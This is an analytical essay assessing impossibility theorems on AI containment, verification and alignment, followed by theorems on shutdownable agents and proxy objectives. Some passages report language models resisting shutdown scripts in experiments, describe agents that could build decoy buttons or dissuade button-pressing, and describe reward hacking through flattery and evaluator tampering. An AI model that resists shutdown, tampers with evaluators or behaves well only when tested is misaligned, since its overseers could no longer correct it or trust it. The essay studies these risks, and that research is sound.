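Much of the press coverage presented the article as a refutation of AI safety research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but someone deploying an AI system needs to know about one program. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, even if it is written in a language that also allows unpredictable programs.

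Some individual programs are harmless but can't be proved harmless. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, including that the axioms are consistent. For example, a program could search the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics for a contradiction, and harm people only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. But as CSER points out, writing such a program takes deliberate effort. Neither Gödel's theorem nor Rice's gives any reason to think that a particular AI system would be like this.

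*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Applying this to a particular system requires a further step, from what the system could compute to what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues try to supply that step by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that developers could design it not to.

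That reply was easier to make in 2021, before AI agents routinely wrote and ran their own programs. But the theorem doesn't apply to a system just because it can run any program. Harm must also follow when the program halts. For example, a computer that could run any program but whose only output was a small green lamp would be harmless on every input.

Containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it also requires a checker to identify both harmful and harmless programs correctly. A more cautious checker could answer "harmful", "harmless" or "unknown", and its owner could block every program not labeled "harmless". If the checker used that label only when it had a valid proof, no harmful program would get through. The theorem implies only that such a checker would block some harmless programs. The errors that Alfonseca and colleagues think are unavoidable could therefore all be false alarms,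 although enough false alarms would make the AI useless.

Mathematicians have used checkers of this kind on the halting problem. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A "busy beaver" is a machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with the same number of internal states. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state machines that nobody had shown either to halt or to run forever, and suggest that a superintelligence would be even harder to analyse.

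*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled them all. It determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and proves that none of the machines that halt runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes some earlier programs from the same project. Each program recognises a particular way of running forever and returns "unknown" when its test is inconclusive.

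A question that is undecidable in general can have a known answer in every one of 181 million cases. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure for settling busy beavers has to become more complex without limit as the number of states grows, but that no particular number is impossible to settle. Such work can still be very hard, and this result was the first new value of its kind in over 40 years.

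In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) questions whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence or containment. Two chatbots might give identical answers, but if one took a year over each, few people would call the slow one intelligent. A machine might also write a secret on its tape, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and give a harmless output. If intelligence and containment depend on how a machine computes, and not only on its outputs, Rice's theorem doesn't cover them. However, Alfonseca and colleagues derive their main theorem directly from the halting problem, and Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs. The objection is stronger against another of their claims, that no procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, because they rely on Rice's theorem for that.

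### A controller with *n* bits of memory

The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory, and no real machine has that. Suppose a controller for a valve in a chemical plant has *n* bits of memory, so its memory can be in 2^*n* states. At each step, the controller reads one of finitely many inputs, and the input and current state determine its next state and what it does with the valve.

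Here is a way to check it. List the starting state, then every state that the controller can reach from there in one step, then every state that it can reach from those, and stop when a round adds nothing new. The list can't grow beyond 2^*n* states, so the check always ends. If the controller never opens the valve at the wrong time in any of the listed states, it never will, whatever inputs it receives. At a billion states per second, the check could take this long:

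| Bits of memory | States | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | A thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |

A kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it has 2^8,192 possible states. Checking a real program state by state is possible in principle because the number of states is finite, but there are usually too many to check in practice. We can conclude both from counting the states, without Rice's theorem.

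Now suppose the designers add a separate circuit that opens the valve only if the controller requests it *and* the pressure is below a limit. The valve then never opens above the limit, whatever state the controller is in. This proof doesn't get longer as *n* grows, because the designers made the system easy to reason about.

But it proves only one property, and "the valve stays shut above this pressure" is much easier to state precisely than "the system never harms anyone". Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that someone can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. For real AI systems, stating the property may be harder than proving it.

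### Replies about finite systems

Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that restricted programs won't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, which require a general-purpose machine that takes in the state of the world. They may be right, but this prediction about which designs will be useful doesn't follow from the theorem.

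*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful lesson from Rice's theorem. Since no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, it proposes building models from operations already proved to be aligned and guaranteeing that every model halts. This requires a definition of alignment under which any combination of aligned operations is also aligned. But many harms can come from combining parts that are harmless on their own, just as two harmless chemicals can make a poison.

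Gumbau Mezquita gives the fullest answer to proposals like this in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He grants that anyone can, in principle, check a single fixed finite system by exhaustive search. His first reply is that the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, which roughly means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. Chess, for example, is finite, but it has around 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to search completely.

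The second reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem, published in 1950, that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. The bridge premise is that a general AI will keep rewriting itself, so a guarantee has to cover whichever finite system it becomes next. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no fully general AI can be lastingly certified as safe.

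The reply based on Trakhtenbrot's theorem is the best of the replies, because it doesn't assume infinite memory. But the theorem puts no upper limit on the size of the finite structures it covers. If an AI can never use more than a fixed amount of memory, however large, there are only finitely many systems it could become, and checking them all is again possible in principle.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification. If a rule for rewriting programs makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

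A small counterexample shows that this doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it answers 0 to question 0. Each rewrite increases the program's answer to question 0 by its answer to question 1, leaves its answer to question 1 unchanged, and increases every other answer by one. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, and it makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that answers 0 to question 0 and 1 to question 1. But a program that starts by answering 0 to everything will always answer 0 to questions 0 and 1, so it provably stays safe forever, even though its other answers change at every rewrite.

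The theorem covers every possible starting program, but a developer needs a certificate for only one. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of rewrites, though this would somewhat limit self-improvement. The theorem does count against letting a system rewrite itself freely and relying on one general test to catch every dangerous change.

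### Hard to check

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility". The pillar about checking concerns how long a calculation takes, not whether it is possible. It covers AI systems that receive *m* bits of input and can compute any yes-or-no function of them. Deciding whether such a system is safe on all 2^*m* inputs is coNP-complete. This means that a single bad input quickly proves the system unsafe, but nobody knows a quick general method of showing that there are no bad inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

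The bridge premise is that people will tolerate less and less risk as AI becomes more capable, until developers must verify that it fails at most about once in a billion uses. According to the abstract, alignment is "founded on a fundamental logical contradiction", but according to a later section, the results are "not a declaration of impossibility".

The theorem's proof covers only tolerances below 2^−*m*, where *m* is the number of input bits, because the smallest possible fault is one bad input out of 2^*m*. One in a billion is below 2^−*m* only when *m* is 29 or less. A system with 29 bits of input has about 537 million possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can try them all. For larger systems, the proof doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a billion, and random testing can work. A system with a true failure rate above one in a billion would pass 3 billion random tests less than 5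 per cent of the time.

Yao's best reply is that random tests are misleading, because a capable system with bad objectives would look for the rare situations where its safeguards fail and might behave well whenever it was tested. This worry is serious, but it comes from a claim about such a system's objectives, and the coNP theorem adds no support for it.

### Unprovable truths about prompts

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies Gödel's theorem to the filters that companies put around chatbots. It uses Gregory Chaitin's version, which is about the length of computer programs. Suppose someone could prove, for some string of symbols, that every program that prints it is longer than a million bits. Then a program could search through all possible proofs, find the first one of this kind, and print its string.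 The search program might be only a few thousand bits long, including about 20 bits to write the number one million, which would contradict the proof. So there are no such proofs, even though infinitely many strings can only be printed by programs longer than a million bits.

Vassilev's theorem is that no checker of statements about the prompts a policy forbids can verify every true one. The bridge premise is that a true statement the checker can't verify corresponds to a forbidden prompt that the filter will miss. Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some harmful prompts through.

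The unverifiable statement in the proof is about how long a program has to be to print the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would let no harmful ones through, even though there would still be true statements about program length that no checker could verify.

A second theorem covers real chatbots, which limit the length of a prompt. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a filter could in principle check each prompt against a complete list of forbidden ones. Vassilev answers that there are not enough resources on Earth to go through all the possible prompts. That is true, but it is the problem of the 2^*n* states again, and it does not depend on Gödel's theorem. Vassilev still recommends looking for new attacks and updating the policy to cover them.

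### Functions with sudden jumps

A second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), is about neural networks themselves rather than procedures for checking them. It starts from the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. Yao then cites a theorem of Hassler Whitney to claim that almost every smooth function is densely packed with "catastrophes", points where a tiny change in the input changes the output drastically. The bridge premise is that useful tasks require functions like these. As evidence, Yao points to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that cause a network to make bad mistakes. Yao concludes that every useful network has dense catastrophic failures that no training can remove.

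Whitney's result doesn't support this claim. He showed that a typical smooth map from the plane to itself has folds along certain curves and cusps at isolated points, and is well behaved everywhere else. The universal approximation theorem doesn't support the claim either, because it describes what networks in general can represent, not what a particular trained network does.

A "catastrophe" in this sense also needn't be harmful. A smoke alarm, for example, is supposed to change its output abruptly when the smoke reaches a certain level. In one worked example, Yao calculates that a safe network can have a complexity of at most about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters, so even a network with a single parameter would be over 30,000 times above the limit.

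Yao acknowledges that networks work well in practice, and suggests that ordinary inputs rarely hit the bad points but unusual or hostile inputs can. Adversarial examples support this without Whitney's theorem.

### Running the three checks

To rebuild the argument, we have to delete the theorems along with words like "impossible" and "never". The strongest version that remains is something like this:

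1. The number of states or inputs grows exponentially with a system's size, so nobody can check a large system case by case.
2. Some large systems have short proofs of safety because their designers planned for them, but developers train neural networks without choosing how they work inside.
3. Nobody has defined serious harm precisely enough to prove that an AI system won't cause it.
4. So developers are unlikely to be able to prove, any time soon, that an advanced general-purpose AI system will never do serious harm.

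This conclusion is still worrying, and it follows from complexity and experience. Neither it nor the theorems imply that alignment is impossible. A system can be safe even if nobody can prove that it is, and Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point about systems that modify themselves. Rice's theorem covers only properties that some programs have and others lack, so it applies to safety only if some programs are safe. If every program were unsafe, a procedure that always answered "unsafe" would be correct.

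Many other theorems could be cited for the same conclusion, but they share a weakness. Gumbau Mezquita presents the barriers to checking a fixed system, a changing system and a system's supervisor as one recurring obstruction. That makes the theory more unified, but these barriers then don't give the conclusion independent support. The theorems of Rice, Trakhtenbrot, and Alfonseca and colleagues, and Yao's result about coNP, all concern methods that must work for every system in some very broad class. Developers can avoid all of these barriers at once by restricting themselves to systems they can reason about.

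Comparing strengths shows that the theorems rule out every possible procedure but imply nothing about any particular system.

| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless. | Needed, and the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues supports it | Only a proof could rule out every procedure. |
| Nobody can ever prove that any advanced AI system is safe. | Needed, but no cited theorem supports it | Developers might build a system that they can reason about. |
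| Checking large AI systems completely is impractical. | Replaceable | The number of states and the experience of engineers are enough. |
| Alignment is impossible. | Needed, but no cited theorem supports it | A system can be safe without a proof. |

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Few readers will check the proofs in these papers, but a proof assistant could. Proof assistants, such as Coq and Lean, are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Blanchard and colleagues used Coq for the five-state machines, so readers can trust the result without checking 181 million cases by hand.

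A computer check would catch at least one mistake in *The Alignment Trap*. Yao tries to extend results about perfect safety to any tolerance ε above zero, with a theorem that the systems with a failure rate of at most ε have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen system has no chance of being one of them. In the proof, Yao takes a stricter tolerance δ and treats the systems that meet ε as a subset of those that meet δ. This is backwards, because the systems that fail at most once in a thousand uses are a subset of those that fail at most once in a hundred.

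The conclusion can't be right either, since every system meets a tolerance of 100 per cent. It also conflicts with Yao's simulation, in which 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

In June 2025, Yao announced that verification of the core theorems in Lean was in progress. A claim that they are machine-checked needs a citation to the completed Lean files, not this announcement.

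Even a complete verification would not test the bridge premise. Another of Yao's theorems is that training will almost never produce a perfectly safe system. Its axioms are that perfectly safe systems form an extremely thin set, that training starts from a random point, and that a training path that starts outside such a set never enters it. The conclusion follows almost immediately, and Lean would no doubt accept it. But readers want to know whether safe systems are really so rare and whether training really misses them, and the proof assumes both.

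The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues would probably pass a computer check as well. The routine that harms people would appear in the proof as a label with no further meaning, and the check couldn't show whether any real AI system will run arbitrary programs and do harm when they halt.

Developers can also use proof assistants to prove things about particular systems. CSER mentions an operating system that researchers have verified this way. Like any safety proof, these proofs cover only a description of the system. The proof about the valve, for example, assumes that the pressure sensor works.

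## Applying the checks to theorems on shutdown and proxy goals

A theorem about a narrow class of systems can be more useful than one about all possible programs, especially to someone deciding which system to build. Such theorems exist for agents with a shutdown button and for agents that maximise an incomplete score.

### Thornley's three theorems

A common reply to worries about AI is that we could just switch a dangerous system off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to build an agent that we could switch off. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last requirement matters because developers might reject a safe but useless design in favor of a useful one.

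The problem comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they also wanted an agent that doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and stays correctable as it changes. Their theorems showed that expected utility maximisers often have incentives to cause or prevent a button press. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and give conditions under which agents act on this incentive.

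His first theorem concerns a moment when the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get them to press it. An agent that meets six conditions will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause it if it prefers what would happen after shutdown. For example, suppose an agent whose goal is to discover facts expects to find ten more if it stays on and none if it shuts down. It thinks people will press the button with probability 0.5 if it does nothing, 0.1 if it tries to stop them and 0.9 if it encourages them. It can then expect five facts from doing nothing, nine from trying to stop them and one from encouraging them, so it tries to stop them. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers, or even on expected utility.

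The second theorem shows that an agent that cares how well it does will usually have a preference about when it shuts down. Suppose the agent could have a short run or a long run, and could find anything from 0 to 5 facts in either. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent has to prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it were indifferent between a long run with 3 facts and a short run with 4, and also between that long run and a short run with 5, it would have to be indifferent between the two short runs, but it prefers the one with 5 facts. So for each of the 6 long runs, there is at most one short run that the agent finds equally good, and it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

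According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown or, in some cases, to cause it. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and a day without discoveries is worth nothing to it. Then it would rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and shut down tonight, so it would give up 50 facts to stay on. Some patient agents would instead give something up to bring about shutdown.

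### Choosing a condition to drop

Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist. Anyone who wants to be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button must ensure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. In 2024 he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

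| Condition | Meaning | Prospects for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead. | Poor, since an agent that didn't would be useless |
| Better Chances | If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X. | Poor, for the same reason |
| Transitivity | Its preferences don't go round in circles. | It is hard to see how this would help |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it. | It is hard to see how this would help |
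| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. | Some promise, but Soares and colleagues found that agents of this kind can still fail to be shutdownable |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself. | A natural candidate, but hard to train reliably |
| Completeness (second and third theorems only) | It has no preferential gaps. | Under investigation in 2024 |

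The sixth row is the obvious place to start. Developers could penalise an agent whenever it blocks the shutdown button. But the agent might learn to avoid only the methods they penalised, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to stop it when the reward for tampering is unusually large. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either failure, so Thornley thinks such training can be at most part of the solution.

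The remaining assumption is completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents with Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens from start to finish. In the example with 36 pairs, such an agent prefers more facts to fewer within each length but has a preferential gap in every pair of different lengths. Dropping completeness blocks the proof that the agent will tamper but doesn't prove that it won't. Thornley therefore adds further conditions and proves that they imply "Neutrality+", which means roughly that the agent ignores how likely each length is when it decides what to do.

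In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents towards this by penalising them for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents collect coins in small grid worlds and can press a button that delays their shutdown. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to choose almost randomly between trajectory lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

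He also points out a drawback of neutrality. Suppose that an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent will always delay shutdown and collect 10. A fully neutral agent will do so half the time and average 5.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that both agents get the maximum score on their measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. The loss is partly intended, since the agent could get the extra coins only by delaying its own shutdown. But the loss is real in cases where people would want the agent to keep working, as they sometimes would.

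### What remains of the case for that design

The general worry about shutdown doesn't depend on these theorems, because the coffee argument and some experiments support it. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models at the time avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so confusion about the instructions may have caused much of it. These results are enough to support the claim that some systems may resist shutdown, but not a claim about systems that are about to cause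 a catastrophe.

The case for preferential gaps does depend on the theorems. Without them, a designer worried about shutdown could penalise tampering, make the agent impatient, make it indifferent to shutdown, or give it gaps, and the coffee argument doesn't favour any of these. The second theorem favours gaps because it shows that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences that don't depend on which options are available, and it cares about its results, it will usually care about how long it lives too. The experiments show that developers can train something close to gaps in a small world, but they don't show why a simpler design would fail.

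If the rebuilt argument keeps the proof of the second theorem, it still depends on that theorem. The proof is only a few lines long, but it isn't common sense, since most people who first think about the problem would probably try indifference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* offers another route, treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person. Because this route also relies on theory, it might replace Thornley's theorems without showing that the design works without any theorem.

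The theorems are therefore needed for the claim that a designer must give up at least one of their conditions, and they support it. They don't establish that completeness is the right one to give up, which depends on Thornley's judgement about what training can achieve. Later experiments could overturn that judgement.

Thorstad tests a different conclusion, that it is hard to build competent agents that will shut down on request when they are about to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that the first theorem doesn't support this, because nobody in its setting has *asked* the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop also gives the agent reason to think that carrying on would be a disaster, and if it cares about people's wishes, it won't be indifferent between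 obeying and tampering with the shutdown button.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But it assumes that the agent cares at least somewhat about what people want, and Thornley wanted a safeguard that would work even if training had failed to make it care. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. His dog, for example, doesn't always do what he wants, but won't eat him. How future systems will respond to such warnings is an empirical question, and someone who shares Thorstad's optimism could still want a shutdown button that works even if that optimism is wrong.

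### A score that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent maximises a score that covers only some of the things people value. A town might, for example, let an AI system divide 100 hours of gardening a week between a north park and a south park. The value of each park is the base-10 logarithm of its hours, so going from 1 hour to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Residents care about the sum of the two values, but the system's score counts only the north park.

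| Hours, north park | Hours, south park | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.90 | 3.20 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

The system starts in the first row and moves down. At first this does some good, because the north park was short of gardeners. After the second row, each hour it moves would have done more good in the park it came from. By the end, the score has almost stopped rising, but true utility is still falling and has no lower limit.

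Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any number of valued attributes, and for any continuous score that counts only some of them and rises with each one it counts. The agent can use any method that eventually pushes the score to its maximum. The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. The second is that some attribute missing from the score can fall low enough. For any level of utility, however low, maximising the score will then take true utility to that level or below.

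Changing the example shows what each condition contributes. If an hour of gardening were worth the same in either park, the first condition would fail, because one park could go on gaining for ever at the other's expense while the total stayed the same. The paper proves that the theorem needs this condition. The second condition fails if a local rule guarantees the south park 25 hours. The system then stops at 75 hours for the north park and 25 for the south, where true utility is 3.27, slightly higher than at the start.

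The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the score. In the first row, another hour is worth four times as much in the north park as in the south, so a score that counts only the north park is a good guide. The town could use it until the hours were equal and then replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can keep utility rising if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. They add that the agent must not hinder people who want to adjust its score, which is close to the shutdown problem.

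### Rebuilding from Goodhart's law

Without the theorem, the natural replacement is Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Despite its name, it is not a theorem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

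Some arguments for catastrophic risk use only the rule of thumb. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use it to warn that a powerful system could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. They say this *could* be disastrous and call for precaution because nobody knows how likely that is. An argument like this doesn't depend on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, even if it cites the theorem.

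Experiments add support for the rule of thumb. *The Veto Variable (2026)* describes one by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained systems to score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. During training, the predicted approval kept rising, but actual performance, measured by a second reward model in place of people, peaked and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* lists other ways language models earn high scores without doing what developers want, including long-winded answers, flattery and tampering with the evaluator. The models rarely fail completely, but they learn to appear better than they are.

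The rebuilt argument goes something like this:

1. Developers train AI systems on scores that capture only part of what people want.
2. Higher scores usually go with better results at first, but hard optimisation finds ways to raise the score without improving the results.
3. So proxies often fail under pressure, and the damage could be serious if a system is powerful enough.

This conclusion is replaceable, since the experiments support it without any theorem. But the theorem is needed to prove that *every* fixed and incomplete score eventually leads to unlimited loss under the stated conditions, a claim the rebuilt argument can't support.

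The experiments are also weaker evidence for the theorem's bridge premise than they seem. In the parks example, the score measures the north park perfectly, and the harm comes from taking hours away from the south park, which the score leaves out. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the score is an inaccurate estimate of what it is supposed to measure, and the system exploits the errors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of website rankings that maximise clicks at the expense of users' well-being is closer to the theorem, but someone would still have to show that well-being can fall far enough and that nobody will change the ranking first. In the last row of the table, the south park gets about a third of a second of gardening a week, but even then a real park could not be infinitely bad.

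### When over-optimisation does no harm

Later theorems show that the result of optimising hard for a score depends on the kind of error in the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a score as true quality plus an error, and ask how good the options with extremely high scores are on average. Suppose first that quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, with a variance of 4 for quality and 1 for error. When the score is very high, about 80 per cent of it is true quality on average. In this case, which they call benign, quality and score become less correlated among the top options, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

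The outcome is worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, with huge errors much more common than a bell curve would allow, but huge differences in quality are not. The highest-scoring options are then mostly those with huge errors. If error and quality are independent, pressing harder eventually stops improving quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which poor options tend to have the largest errors, and quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises. All three cases have an imperfect score and unlimited pressure, so those two facts alone aren't enough to predict whether harm will occur.

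Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, aim at the more dramatic conclusion. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes, and prove a minimum for how much information about people's preferences the score must contain if the agent is to stay above a safety threshold *v*:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))]

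Here *w* is roughly how well things would go if the agent pursued an arbitrary objective, and *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one particular outcome. They argue that the minimum will be impractically large, but that depends heavily on the inputs. With *v* = 0.5, *w* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. It becomes prohibitive only if *p* or *w* is far smaller.

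The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent of one another. They also say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and prove that a score containing very little information can still help if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The town's system likewise does some good before it does harm.

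So these theorems alone don't establish that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe by maximising an incomplete score. That forecast also needs evidence that developers will keep the score fixed, that systems will push it to extremes, and that nothing will limit the harm done to whatever the score leaves out.

### Designs and forecasts

The theorems on shutdown and proxies are more useful for supporting claims about a class of designs than for making forecasts. A claim about every design in a class needs a proof for the same reason that a claim that no method can work needs one. Designers also have some control over whether the claim's bridge premise holds. A developer can decide whether to aim for complete preferences, and a town can decide whether to guarantee the south park 25 hours.

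A forecaster can't decide what other people will build or how it will behave, and has to estimate both. Observations of existing systems can inform both estimates, and they can support the kind of claim forecasts tend to make, which uses words like "often" and "some".

Researchers don't need a theorem to find out whether one design works in one grid world, because they can run it. But a forecast that *every* system trained on a fixed score will end in disaster would need something as general as a theorem. Specifying a design also doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Cullen and colleagues' agents choose almost randomly between short and long runs in the worlds where the researchers tested them, but Thornley's proof covers their behaviour elsewhere only if they still have no preference between lengths there.
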